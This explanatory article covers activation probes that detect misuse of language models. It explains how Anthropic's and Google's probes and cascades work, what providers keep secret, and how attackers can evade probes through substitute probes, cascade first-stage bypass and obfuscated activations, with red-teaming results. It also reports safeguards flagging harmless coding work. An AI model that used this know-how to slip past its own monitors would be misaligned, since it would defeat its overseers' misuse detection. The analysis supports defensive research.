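# Hiding the weights and scores of activation probes that detect misuse of language models

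## How an activation probe detects misuse and what a provider can hide

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a large language model's internal state while the model handles a request, and scores how harmful the exchange looks. AI companies, including Anthropic and Google, use probes to catch people who want help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and similar harms. Probes need little extra computation because the model already computes its internal state to answer. Users send and receive text through an interface called an API and can't see what happens in between, so the company that runs the model (the provider) can keep nearly everything about its probe secret.

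How far a provider should rely on hiding a probe's weights and scores is less clear. Security engineers have distrusted defences that depend on secrecy since the nineteenth century. Yet access to a probe can help an attacker a great deal. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) found that attackers who could compute a probe's scores could often cut the share of harmful exchanges it caught from 100% to zero, while the model still gave harmful answers about 90% of the time.

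### From request to verdict

A language model splits a request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand, called an activation. The activation contains information about the meaning of the text so far, and harmful requests tend to produce activations that differ consistently from those produced by harmless ones.

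The simplest kind of probe, a linear one, picks up that difference with a weighted sum. If $h$ is the activation at a chosen layer, the probe consists of a list of weights $w$ of the same length and a single number $b$, the bias, and it computes

$$\text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $w \cdot h$ is the sum of each number in the activation multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts that sum to a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic use this form in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, applying it either to one layer's activations or to those of several layers joined end to end. They estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate language model doing the same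 job.

The weights come from training. The provider collects exchanges labelled harmful or harmless and runs them through the guarded model (the language model whose activations the probe reads). It records the activations, then adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the harmful examples score high and the harmless ones low. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building bioweapons. Anthropic's Claude models wrote all the prompts, following a document that set out permitted and restricted content.

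For example, a four-dimensional activation might be $h = (0.8, -1.2, 0.5, 2.0)$, with probe weights $w = (1.5, -0.5, -1.0, 0.9)$ and bias $b = -1.5$. The weighted sum is 1.2 + 0.6 − 0.5 + 1.8 = 3.1. Adding the bias gives 1.6, and $\sigma(1.6)$ is about 0.83.

The provider needs a threshold to decide whether to flag a score of 0.83. Suppose it scores 1,000 harmless exchanges and ten of them score above 0.71. If it sets the threshold at 0.71, the probe flags the request at 0.83, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless exchanges flagged, is 1%. Suppose the provider also scores 200 exchanges it knows to be harmful, and 184 score above 0.71. The probe's recall, the share of harmful exchanges flagged, is then 92% at a 1% false positive rate. A harmful request whose sum is 0.4 scores 0.60 and is one of the sixteen the probe misses. Bailey and colleagues report recall at this same 1% rate,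 reasoning that a chatbot should not refuse harmless requests too often.

The 1% is only an estimate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives a formula for how many independent harmless samples a provider needs to set a threshold. To be 95% sure that the true false positive rate stays within 5%, the provider needs at least 59 samples, and for a limit of 1% it needs 299. Even with enough samples, the threshold may have to be strict. With 1,000 samples, Gao's rule would place it where four harmless exchanges exceed it, rather than the ten that 1% would suggest. A stricter threshold misses more harm, and the loss can be severe. In one of Gao's tests, on AI agents that meet malicious instructions planted in the results of their tools, a probe ranked unsafe attempts above safe ones about 92% of the time. At a threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38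 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. That is fewer cases than the minimum Gao had set in advance, but the example is still a warning against judging a probe by how well it ranks.

Providers can also choose a probe's threshold by weighting false alarms against missed attacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses the threshold that minimises a weighted error, in which wrongly flagging ordinary traffic counts ten times as heavily as missing an attack.

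The example so far has had a single token, but a real prompt may have thousands, and the probe has to combine them into one score, for instance by averaging or by taking the highest value of a running average. It can also score the model's answer as the model writes it, so the probe can flag an answer before it is finished. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues do this token by token, smoothing the scores so that one odd token does not trigger a flag.

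Finally, the provider acts on the probe's result. It may block whatever the probe flags, or it may use a cascade, in which the probe screens all traffic and a detector that needs more compute examines the suspicious part. Kramár and colleagues describe a cascade with two thresholds. The system accepts an exchange that scores below the lower threshold, flags one that scores above the upper threshold, and asks a language model to judge anything in between. If a first flag leads only to a second check, the provider can set the probe's threshold much lower. The user sees the decision of the whole cascade, which need not match the probe's.

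### What a provider can hide

*Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine-learning systems, lists four things an attacker may know about a classifier: its training data, the features it uses, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. If the classifier runs behind an API, the attacker's knowledge also depends on which outputs the provider reveals.

- The probe's existence. An attacker who does not know about a detector cannot aim at it, and prepares attacks against the guarded model alone. The secret is fragile, since an answer that breaks off in the middle already suggests a monitor. It also makes test results hard to interpret. The red-teamers (people who attack a system in order to test it) whose prompts Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used knew nothing of the probes, and the study warns that probes might do worse under direct attack.
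- The training data. Without it, an attacker who wants a substitute probe, one trained to stand in for the hidden one, must collect or generate examples of their own. They are not guessing blind, because a provider's usage policy states in broad terms what it forbids.
- The architecture. The probe may be linear, or a small neural network, or a design that learns which tokens deserve the most weight, and each can pool its scores in several ways. An attacker without this knowledge may build a substitute of the wrong form.
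- The layers. Kramár and colleagues read one layer from the middle of the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues got their best results from reading all of them. An attacker who does not know the choice has to allow for several possibilities.
- The weights and bias. This is probably the largest loss. Anyone who has both these numbers and the guarded model can score any text on their own machine, as often as they like, and can calculate how each small change in an activation would move the score. Anyone who lacks them needs a substitute, or else has to send queries to the provider, which can count them.
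- The threshold. Even with a perfect copy of the weights, an attacker would know that a text scores 0.65 without knowing whether 0.65 passes. They would have to leave a margin. The threshold is a single number, though, and every visible verdict narrows the range in which it can lie.
- The scores. If the API returned 0.83 for one attempt and 0.79 for the next, the attacker would know that the second came closer. If it returns no scores, both attempts look the same.
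- The verdict. A visible block tells the attacker that an attempt failed. The provider can withhold even that by recording the flag and letting the answer through, at the price of releasing a harmful answer. A vaguely worded refusal hides part of it, since the guarded model's own training also makes it refuse many requests and the user may be unable to tell the two apart.

### Access to the model and access to the probe

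Researchers describe attacks by the access they assume. An attacker with white-box access sees the weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. An attacker with grey-box access sees scores or output probabilities but not the weights. An attacker with black-box access sees only what an ordinary user sees.

Papers define "black-box" and "gray-box" differently. In the 2025 edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST (2025)), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls an attacker black-box if they can query a system and receive labels or confidence scores. It reserves "gray-box" for partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters. Bailey and colleagues call an attacker grey-box if they see the guarded model's raw output values and the probe's output, which is the sense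 used here. An attack that one paper calls black-box may therefore have relied on scores that a provider would never return.

A single label also doesn't distinguish access to the guarded model from access to the probe. Carlini and Wagner (2017) made this distinction in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, a study of detectors that protect image classifiers. Their "perfect-knowledge" attacker has the detector's parameters, while their "zero-knowledge" attacker does not know that a detector exists. Their "limited-knowledge" attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. When the classifier and detector are separate models, Carlini and Wagner give this attacker the classifier because they want to measure how much security the detector adds.

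For probes, the combinations work out as follows.

| Guarded model | Probe | What an attacker can do without querying the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Weights public | Weights public | Compute every score exactly |
| Weights public | Hidden | Compute every activation and train a substitute probe on them |
| Hidden | Weights public | Very little, since the weights apply to activations that only the provider can compute |
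| Hidden | Hidden | Practise on other models and hope that the results carry over |

The third row follows from the formula, because a probe's weights fit the activations of one particular model and are meaningless without the $h$ they multiply. The second row is common. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) notes that many providers host openly released models such as Qwen and Kimi, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini belong in the fourth row. An experiment that gives the attacker full access to both parts tests the case in the first row, and its results do not carry over to the fourth without further evidence.

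### Kerckhoffs's principle and the weights as a key

The standard argument against relying on secrecy comes from military ciphers. Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) set out six requirements for an army's cipher system. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third is that users must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will. Kerckhoffs objected to relying on the secrecy of a system's material part, meaning the tables, codebooks and mechanical devices that an army has to hand out to many people, because any engagement involving one of those people could expose it. His objection did not apply to keeping the key secret.

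Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern version of the principle, in which security must rest on the choice of keys alone and everything else counts as public knowledge. More generally, he treats every secret as a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace. The opposite approach, "security through obscurity", protects a system only as long as nobody finds out how it works.

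Machine-learning researchers have adopted the principle. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye, Papernot and colleagues (2019) argue that a defender cannot reasonably expect its algorithm to stay secret, even from attackers who can only send queries. They allow a defence to keep a limited secret, provided that the secret is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

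By that standard, most of what a provider can hide about a probe is obscurity. Its existence, its architecture and its choice of layers are design decisions, known to many employees and awkward to change once they leak. The weights have a better claim to be a key. They can stay on the provider's servers, which removes the worry Kerckhoffs had about codebooks in the field. They are also replaceable, since training a probe is cheap: Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs from 100 random starting points and kept the best. (Kerckhoffs himself thought the freedom to change keys essential, but called it a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on during a long campaign.)

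Unlike a cryptographic key, which is random and cannot be inferred from other information, a probe's weights are learned from data. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018), which proposed building secret keys into classifiers, requires the key to be independent of the data, because otherwise an attacker could learn it from the training set. A probe's weights cannot meet this requirement because they summarise the difference between harmful and harmless activations in the guarded model. Anyone with that model and a similar set of examples can train a probe to find much the same difference. *Wild Patterns* describes training a surrogate on comparable data as the usual way for an attacker to estimate a classifier's unknown parameters. Replacing a probe's weights also helps less than replacing a key, because training a linear probe has essentially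 one best solution, and a provider that retrains on the same data from a new random start gets nearly the same weights.

An attacker can also use an approximate copy of a probe, because slightly wrong weights give slightly wrong scores. With a modern cipher, by contrast, a key that is wrong in one digit turns the message into gibberish. Suppose an attacker's substitute for the toy probe above has weights (1.4, −0.6, −0.8, 1.0) and the same bias. None of the weights match, but the request that scored 0.83 now scores 0.87 and gets the same verdict. Two probes that agree on an ordinary request may still disagree on a text built to fool one of them, so keeping the weights secret may still offer some protection. How much depends on how closely an outsider's probe resembles the provider's. The activation-watermarking monitor avoids that dependence by relying on a secret key drawn from a known distribution,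 with everything else about the method assumed public.

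## What Anthropic and Google publish and withhold about their deployed probes

Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, both published designs for their misuse probes in January 2026 but withheld the weights. They drew different conclusions about how well their defences resist determined attackers, though neither reported a test in which attackers had the probe's weights.

### Anthropic's first probes

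Anthropic turned to probes to save computing power. Its original Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025, were separate language models that screened prompts and answers for help with weapons of mass destruction. According to Anthropic, they increased computation by 23.7%. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared probes with separate language models of several sizes on prompts about bioweapons. Their best probes performed about as well as a separate model 2% the size of the one being guarded, and added almost no computation. Using a probe as the first stage of a cascade cut the computation needed for detection more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy.

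These results came from a fixed collection of attacks, none of which targeted the probes. About 4,000 were reworked versions of a set list of dangerous biology questions, and another 2,500 came from red-teamers attacking other classifiers on other Claude models. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned about direct attacks on probes partly because a probe is built into the model that the attacker is trying to manipulate.

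They also pointed out that an attacker can bypass a cascade's stronger classifier by making the weak first stage confident that a prompt is harmless, because the stronger classifier examines only what the first stage passes on. This weakness doesn't always show up in ordinary test scores. In some of their tests, the cascade did slightly better than its strong second stage alone, because the two stages made different mistakes and the first screened out some of the second's false alarms. An attacker who deliberately looks for the first stage's mistakes could eliminate that gain.

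### How Constitutional Classifiers++ works

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described a system in which a linear probe reads every layer of the model it guards and scores every exchange. The probe escalates some exchanges, and its score also counts towards the final decision on them. In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks when its threshold was set to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chats.

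The probe has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges may open with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turn harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on the shared opening. To avoid this, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first average the scores over the latest 16 tokens. If $z_t$ is the weighted sum at token $t$ before the sigmoid (the logit), the smoothed value is

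$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

They then weight each token's training error by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

A token with a smoothed logit of 3 counts about 148 times as much as one with −2, since $e^5 \approx 148$. The penalty is therefore almost zero when the probe rates the harmless opening as harmless, and large when it raises a confident false alarm. After training, the system replaces the 16-token average with a running average, which requires storing only one number.

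When the probe's score passes a first threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a version of the small language model Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this task. The system then combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the system refuses any exchange with a final value above 0. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final value is 0.65 and the system refuses. If the classifier instead gives −3, the final value is −0.25 and the system allows the exchange. The combination helps because the errors of the probe and the classifier are more independent of each other than the errors of two separate classifiers.

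The system still has the weakness of a cascade, because the second classifier never sees an exchange that scores below the first threshold. An attacker who could lower the probe's score would gain an advantage at both stages. Anthropic can protect the system by setting the first threshold low. During December 2025 it ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores live requests without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, the second stage would examine about 55,000 and the system would refuse about 500. To get past the probe, a harmful exchange would have to score below the top 5.5% of ordinary traffic, which is much harder than staying below the top 0.05%.

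Anthropic's public summary describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper gives it as the refusal rate on all queries. The two rates are almost the same if nearly all traffic is harmless. Neither rate measures how much harmful traffic got through.

The summary also argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. That may be true of attackers who can only send text, but Bailey and colleagues showed that those who can compute a probe's gradients often succeed in manipulating these representations.

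### What the red-teaming measured

Anthropic paid outside red-teamers to break the finished system. They made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. Each red-teamer tried to find a single strategy for getting detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it earned at least half the marks of an answer from a model without safeguards. Anthropic called a strategy a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions. The red-teamers found one, after 30 hours of work. No strategy succeeded on all eight, so Anthropic says nobody found a universal jailbreak.

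That statement relies on a strict reading of "universal". Cunningham, Wei and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a strategy that works on most of the target questions in a domain. The one high-risk vulnerability must have worked on six or seven of the eight questions, so it seems to meet that definition.

The number of vulnerabilities is also too small to show much about the probe's contribution. Red-teamers had found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the original type of classifier, and five in 569,000 against a cascade without probes. If the new system were as easy to break as the original, they would have found 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts. Assuming attempts are independent, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time, and nearly half the time if the system were as easy to break as the cascade without probes. The new system uses far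 less compute than that cascade and is probably at least comparable in strength, but the red-teaming is weak evidence that it is stronger.

The testers had API access to the guarded model, sample questions and the rubrics for grading answers. Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for a successful attack. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues don't mention any access to the probe's weights or scores. The testers were therefore in much the same position as an ordinary user with plenty of time and a financial incentive, and the results measure the combined protection from the classifiers and their secrecy. To measure the effect of secrecy separately, Anthropic would have needed a second group of testers with the probe's weights or scores.

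A bounty programme can also miss jailbreaks that better-equipped attackers would find. Bounty hunters found no strategy that worked on all eight questions against the cascade without probes. Experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for that cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### The probes guarding Claude Fable

Anthropic has since used the same kind of cascade for more capable models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a general-use model released in June, describes a probe that screens all traffic for harmful cybersecurity requests and sends suspicious exchanges to a separate language model. The probe's and the second model's judgements together determine whether to block the exchange. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, describes the same arrangement but changes the term for the traffic that the probe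 flags and escalates from "suspicious" to "cyber related".

If the new wording reflects a change in the probe, the change would partly address the weakness of cascades, because an attacker would have to disguise a conversation's subject as well as its harmful purpose to get past the first stage. OpenAI's cascade already filtered by subject in 2025. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that its first tier was a fast classifier that checked whether content was about biology, and that a classifier requiring more compute examined the content that was. In the description they quote, OpenAI calls the first tier a "classifier model" and does not mention activations, so the description is not evidence that OpenAI uses probes.

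The largest test for Fable 5 was a public bounty on a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic used the same second-stage classifier but had to train a new probe for Opus 4.8 on the same data. About 100,000 attempts produced two successes on individual tasks and no universal jailbreak. Participants had no API access, which ruled out heavy automation, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic lists both restrictions as reasons for caution.

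Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute got further using different methods, a combination of manual and automated attacks on Fable 5's safeguards. Within a few hours they were getting answers to single questions about offensive hacking. After roughly two more days they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a complete long one. The institute warned against using those times to measure the safeguards' relative strength, because its testing window was short and it had to adapt its methods. Even so, its results suggest that a skilled attacker can do more than the bounty showed.

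Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that could go back and try again after a block, for up to 400 turns. It completed 5% of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with that model's usual safeguards. Anthropic reports that the testing company Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 in about 74 hours and 6,500 requests.

### What users see when a safeguard fires

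Fable 5's users can tell when a classifier has stopped a request. In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and a notice names the model that replied. In the API, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a reason with a category, so an attacker learns more than they would from a vague refusal.

In the first version of the Fable 5 system card, quoted in a comment in the Hacker News thread *System Card*, Anthropic announced measures to make Claude less effective at helping people develop frontier language models. Unlike the safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, these would not be visible to the user. Two days after publication, Anthropic revised the card to describe a safeguard that visibly hands the request to an Opus model. The original measures may never have involved a probe, but they show that a provider can hide a verdict by making the answer worse instead of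 blocking it.

If Anthropic hid the verdicts of Fable's safeguards, many people with harmless requests would receive worse answers without knowing why. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch to another model, so up to one session in twenty may have involved one. This rate is not comparable with the earlier 0.05%, which counted single queries and covered a narrower range of subjects. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic acknowledges that a classifier it added later flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It expects fewer false alarms from Fable 5.1 than from Fable 5 at launch, although it still blocks some harmless work as a margin of safety.

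### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind's published work concerns cyberattacks, where harmful requests closely resemble ordinary security work. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on activations from a single layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. These probes use only the user's input, whereas Anthropic's probe also uses the model's answer.

Much of Google's work on probes deals with long prompts. Its researchers trained probes on short prompts, but Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, in which a harmful request may take up a few lines. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88%. Training the attention probe on long prompts as well cut its miss rate to about 1% but raised the cost of training 22-fold.

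The probe they selected avoids that cost by looking for the worst short stretch of text. A small neural network first transforms each activation, and the probe then computes a value $v_j$ for how harmful token $j$ looks and a positive weight $a_j$ for how much it matters. It takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}, \qquad \text{result} = \max_t \bar v_t$$

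A harmful passage raises the probe's score by the same amount whether a hundred or a million harmless tokens surround it. After training only on short prompts, the probe missed 3% of attacks in long prompts, but it missed 26% of conversations that become malicious over several turns. Its miss rate ranged from about 2% on publicly known jailbreaks to 42% on rewritten prompts. Having Gemini 2.5 Flash check the least certain 8% of cases reduced the overall error below that of either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

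Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and adjusts to it. They add that a significant reduction may be impossible. This is much more pessimistic than Anthropic's assessment, but the two companies set different tests. An attack on Google's probe succeeds if one harmful prompt gets past it. Anthropic's main result concerns strategies that work across a whole set of questions, against a system that also checks the answers and has a second classifier behind the probe. Anthropic's safeguards could pass that test and still let through a fair number of individual attacks.

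Google used these findings when it deployed probes on versions of Gemini that the public can use. Kramár and colleagues say their work "informed" the deployment, but do not say which of the published designs Google chose, or whether it uses any of them unchanged.

### What each company disclosed

The table covers Anthropic's January 2026 system and the Gemini probes that Kramár and colleagues describe. The information on the visible verdict in Anthropic's system comes from the Fable cards.

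| Item | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Existence and purpose | Published | Published |
| Training data | Method published, examples withheld | Sources and sizes published, most prompts withheld |
| Architecture | Linear, with smoothing and training formulas | Several designs with formulas and settings; deployed design not specified |
| Layers | All | One, halfway through, in the research; deployed choice not specified |
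| Weights and bias | Withheld | Withheld |
| Thresholds | Shares escalated and flagged published, cut-offs withheld | Rule for choosing published, deployed value withheld |
| Scores | No score in the described API response | Not described |
| Verdict | Visible, with a category in the API | Not described |

Both companies have published most of the design of their probes, and the training details would help an outsider trying to build a similar one. Google's training set had only 3,175 examples, of which 1,928 were short attack prompts, so an outsider could attempt this without a very large dataset. They would still lack Gemini's activations, which only Google can compute.

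Anthropic's probe reads every layer of the model, so there is no choice of layer to hide. Hiding that choice would have added little protection. If the probe read one secret layer of a 46-layer model, an attacker who could compute the activations could train 46 substitute probes, one for each layer. Reading every layer caught more attacks, which matters more than the small protection lost.

Neither company gives security as its reason for withholding the weights, and Anthropic may be withholding them to keep its models' architecture private. An all-layer linear probe has one weight for every number in every layer's activation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give the example of a 27-billion-parameter model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, so a probe on it would have 188,416 weights. Publishing the weights of such a probe for Claude would reveal its number of layers multiplied by the size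 of each layer's activation. Anthropic keeps such details private. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues withheld the architecture of their largest model "for commercial reasons", and *Behold Mythos!*, a news report by DeepLearning.AI, lists the architecture and parameter count of the model behind Fable 5 as undisclosed.

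## Whether evading one probe also evades a hidden one

Hiding a probe's weights gives less protection when the guarded model is public, as Qwen and Kimi are. An attacker can then practise on the guarded model itself instead of on other models, by training a substitute probe on its activations and searching for harmful requests that the substitute scores as harmless. Secrecy helps only if the hidden probe still flags those requests.

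### How much of a change carries over

If both probes are linear, the answer depends mainly on the angle between their lists of weights. Take each probe's score to be its weighted sum before the sigmoid, which ranks exchanges in the same order. Dividing a probe's weights, bias and threshold by the same positive number changes no verdict, so it does no harm to assume that both lists have length 1, meaning that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Call the substitute's weights $u$ and the hidden probe's weights $v$. Their cosine similarity is

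$$r = u \cdot v$$

It equals 1 if the probes are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. It is negative if they partly oppose each other.

Suppose the attacker changes an activation by $\delta$. The substitute's score changes by $u \cdot \delta$, and because $u$ has length 1, this can never exceed the length of $\delta$. The smallest change that lowers the substitute's score by $D$ therefore points directly against $u$ and has length $D$. Its effect on the hidden score is

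$$\delta = -D\,u, \qquad v \cdot \delta = -D\,(v \cdot u) = -rD$$

Lowering the substitute's score by $D$ therefore lowers the hidden score by $rD$. If a harmful request scores 4 above the hidden threshold, the attacker has to lower the substitute's score by $4/r$ to get it through, which is 5 when $r = 0.8$ and 256 when $r = 1/64$.

The second value is typical of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, where the cosine similarity is usually about $1/\sqrt{4096}$. Half the time it is also negative, and then the hidden score rises as the substitute's falls. (*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* builds a defence on randomly drawn secrets of this kind.)

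An attacker with the hidden weights would need a change of length 4. Secrecy makes the necessary change 25% larger in the first case and 64 times larger in the second. A change as large as the second would probably ruin the model's answer. Bailey and colleagues tried to move a model's activations far from their normal values while keeping its output the same. The output was mostly incoherent by the time the altered activations differed from the originals as much as the activations for two unrelated prompts differ from each other.

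The toy probe described earlier and its substitute have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Real probes can differ much more. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained probes to detect toxic answers from a one-billion-parameter model, each on a different 500 examples from the same dataset. The average cosine similarity between the probes was only 0.25. Gupta and Jenner (2025), in *RL-Obfuscation*, report cosine similarities of 0.6 to 0.7 between probes for Llama 3 8B.

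| Cosine similarity | Example | Fall needed in the substitute's score to remove a hidden margin of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker has the hidden weights | 4 |
| 0.8 | Worked example | 5 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | Probes for Llama 3 8B | 5.7 to 6.7 |
| 0.25 | Toxicity probes trained on 500 examples each | 16 |
| 1/64 | Random directions in 4,096 dimensions | 256 |

When a probe is trained on only 500 examples, its weights partly reflect chance features of that sample. If a provider and an attacker each trained on tens of thousands of similar examples, their probes would probably be more alike.

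### What the formula leaves out

Plain cosine similarity can make two probes look less alike than they are. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes to separate true from false statements in Llama-3.3-70B, using a different kind of statement for each probe, and then tested every probe on the other kinds. Plain cosine similarity accounted for 56% of the variation in how well a probe worked on another probe's data. A version that allows for how activations vary in practice accounted for 98%:

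$$r_\Sigma = \frac{u^\top \Sigma\, v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma\, u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma\, v}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. In effect, $r_\Sigma$ is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test text.

The two measures can differ greatly. For example, activations might consist of two numbers that vary independently, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. Probes with weights (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) have a plain cosine similarity of −0.28, so they seem to work against each other. Yet $r_\Sigma$ is 0.97, because almost all the variation in either score comes from the first number, which both probes weight equally. Real activations also vary much more in some directions than in others. Ying and colleagues found that theirs contained 8,192 numbers but varied mostly along fewer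 than 100 directions. The weights for the other directions hardly affect scores on ordinary text, and they can differ between two probes by chance.

The same algebra works with $r_\Sigma$ if an attacker can most easily change activations in the ways that ordinary text changes them. Lowering the substitute's score by $D$ then lowers the hidden probe's score by $r_\Sigma D$, with each score measured in that probe's own standard deviations. The hidden probe's score may therefore fall much further than a plain similarity of 0.25 would suggest. However, the 98% comes from probes for false statements, tested on text that nobody had written to evade them. An attack may change activations in directions in which ordinary text rarely varies.

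The formula also assumes that the attacker can set the activation freely. A user of an API can only choose words, and each word changes many numbers in many layers. The total change is then $-Du + e$, where $e$ is everything that happens at right angles to the substitute's weights. The hidden score changes by

$$-rD + v \cdot e$$

and the second term can be as large as $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$ times the length of $e$. With $r = 0.8$, $D = 5$ and an $e$ of length 5, the hidden score might fall by 7 or by only 1. If $e$ had nothing to do with harmfulness, its effect would usually be close to zero in thousands of dimensions. But the attacker's request is still harmful. Any sign of harm that the hidden probe detects and the substitute misses may still be there, and it would keep the hidden score up.

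Many probes are not linear. For a small neural network, the direction that lowers the score fastest differs from one activation to the next, so a single $r$ can't describe how two such probes are related. The Gemini probe that Kramár and colleagues selected also keeps the highest value over any run of ten tokens, so an attacker could lower a prompt's average score without lowering that maximum. For probes like these, experiments are a better guide than algebra to whether evading one probe also evades another.

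### Evasion across types of detector

Bailey and colleagues tested whether an attack developed against one detector would also evade others. They first published in December 2024, and a revised version appeared at ICLR 2026. The detectors guarded Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The harmless examples came from UltraChat, a large collection of chats, and XSTest, a set of safe prompts that models often refuse by mistake. The harmful examples were requests paired with harmful answers.

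They compared linear probes trained by logistic regression with MLP probes, which are small neural networks. They also tested anomaly detectors, which learn the normal range of activations from harmless text alone and flag anything outside it. Each detector had an input-based version, which reads the activation at the last token of the prompt, and a generation-based version, which reads every token of the answer.

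Attacks that weren't designed to evade the probes rarely did. Across seven types of published jailbreak, the logistic regression probes caught an average of 84% when run on the prompt and 95% when run on the answer, at a 1% false positive rate. None of these jailbreaks appeared in the probes' training data. This is reassuring for a provider whose attackers don't know about the probe or can't build a similar one.

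The attackers in the transfer tests had white-box access to the model and to one detector. They altered embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model converts tokens into before its first layer. For each detector, they developed a single alteration meant to work on any harmful request, then tested it on new requests. An attack on one linear probe took about ten minutes to develop on a single graphics processor. It got harmful answers 95% of the time and was never flagged. The attackers then tried each attack on detectors it had not targeted.

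| Target of the attack | Detector used in the test | Did evasion carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression probe | MLP probe | Yes |
| Generation-based probe | Input-based probe | Yes |
| Input-based probe | Generation-based probe | No |
| Anomaly detector | Input-based probe | Yes |
| Probe | Anomaly detector | No |

The first result suggests that a provider gains little by hiding whether its probe is linear or a small neural network. The second and third suggest that probes are harder to evade when they read the answer. An attacker who has prepared only for a probe on the prompt will probably fail against one on the answer, but an attacker who has prepared for a probe on the answer is also prepared for one on the prompt. On this evidence, Anthropic's probe, which reads answers, should be harder to evade than the Gemini research probes, which read only the user's input.

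The results for anomaly detectors have a plausible geometric explanation, though Bailey and colleagues describe it as speculative. A probe divides activations into a harmful side and a harmless side. An attack can move an activation to the harmless side but far from any ordinary activation, where an anomaly detector flags it. To evade the anomaly detector, the attack has to place the activation among those of harmless requests, where a probe also gives low scores.

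This is a problem for a provider that relies on keeping its training data secret. Fitting an anomaly detector takes only harmless text, which anyone can get. An attacker with the guarded model could therefore build a useful detector to practice evading without any of the provider's harmful examples. Attacks that evaded anomaly detectors did not reliably evade generation-based probes, which again held up better.

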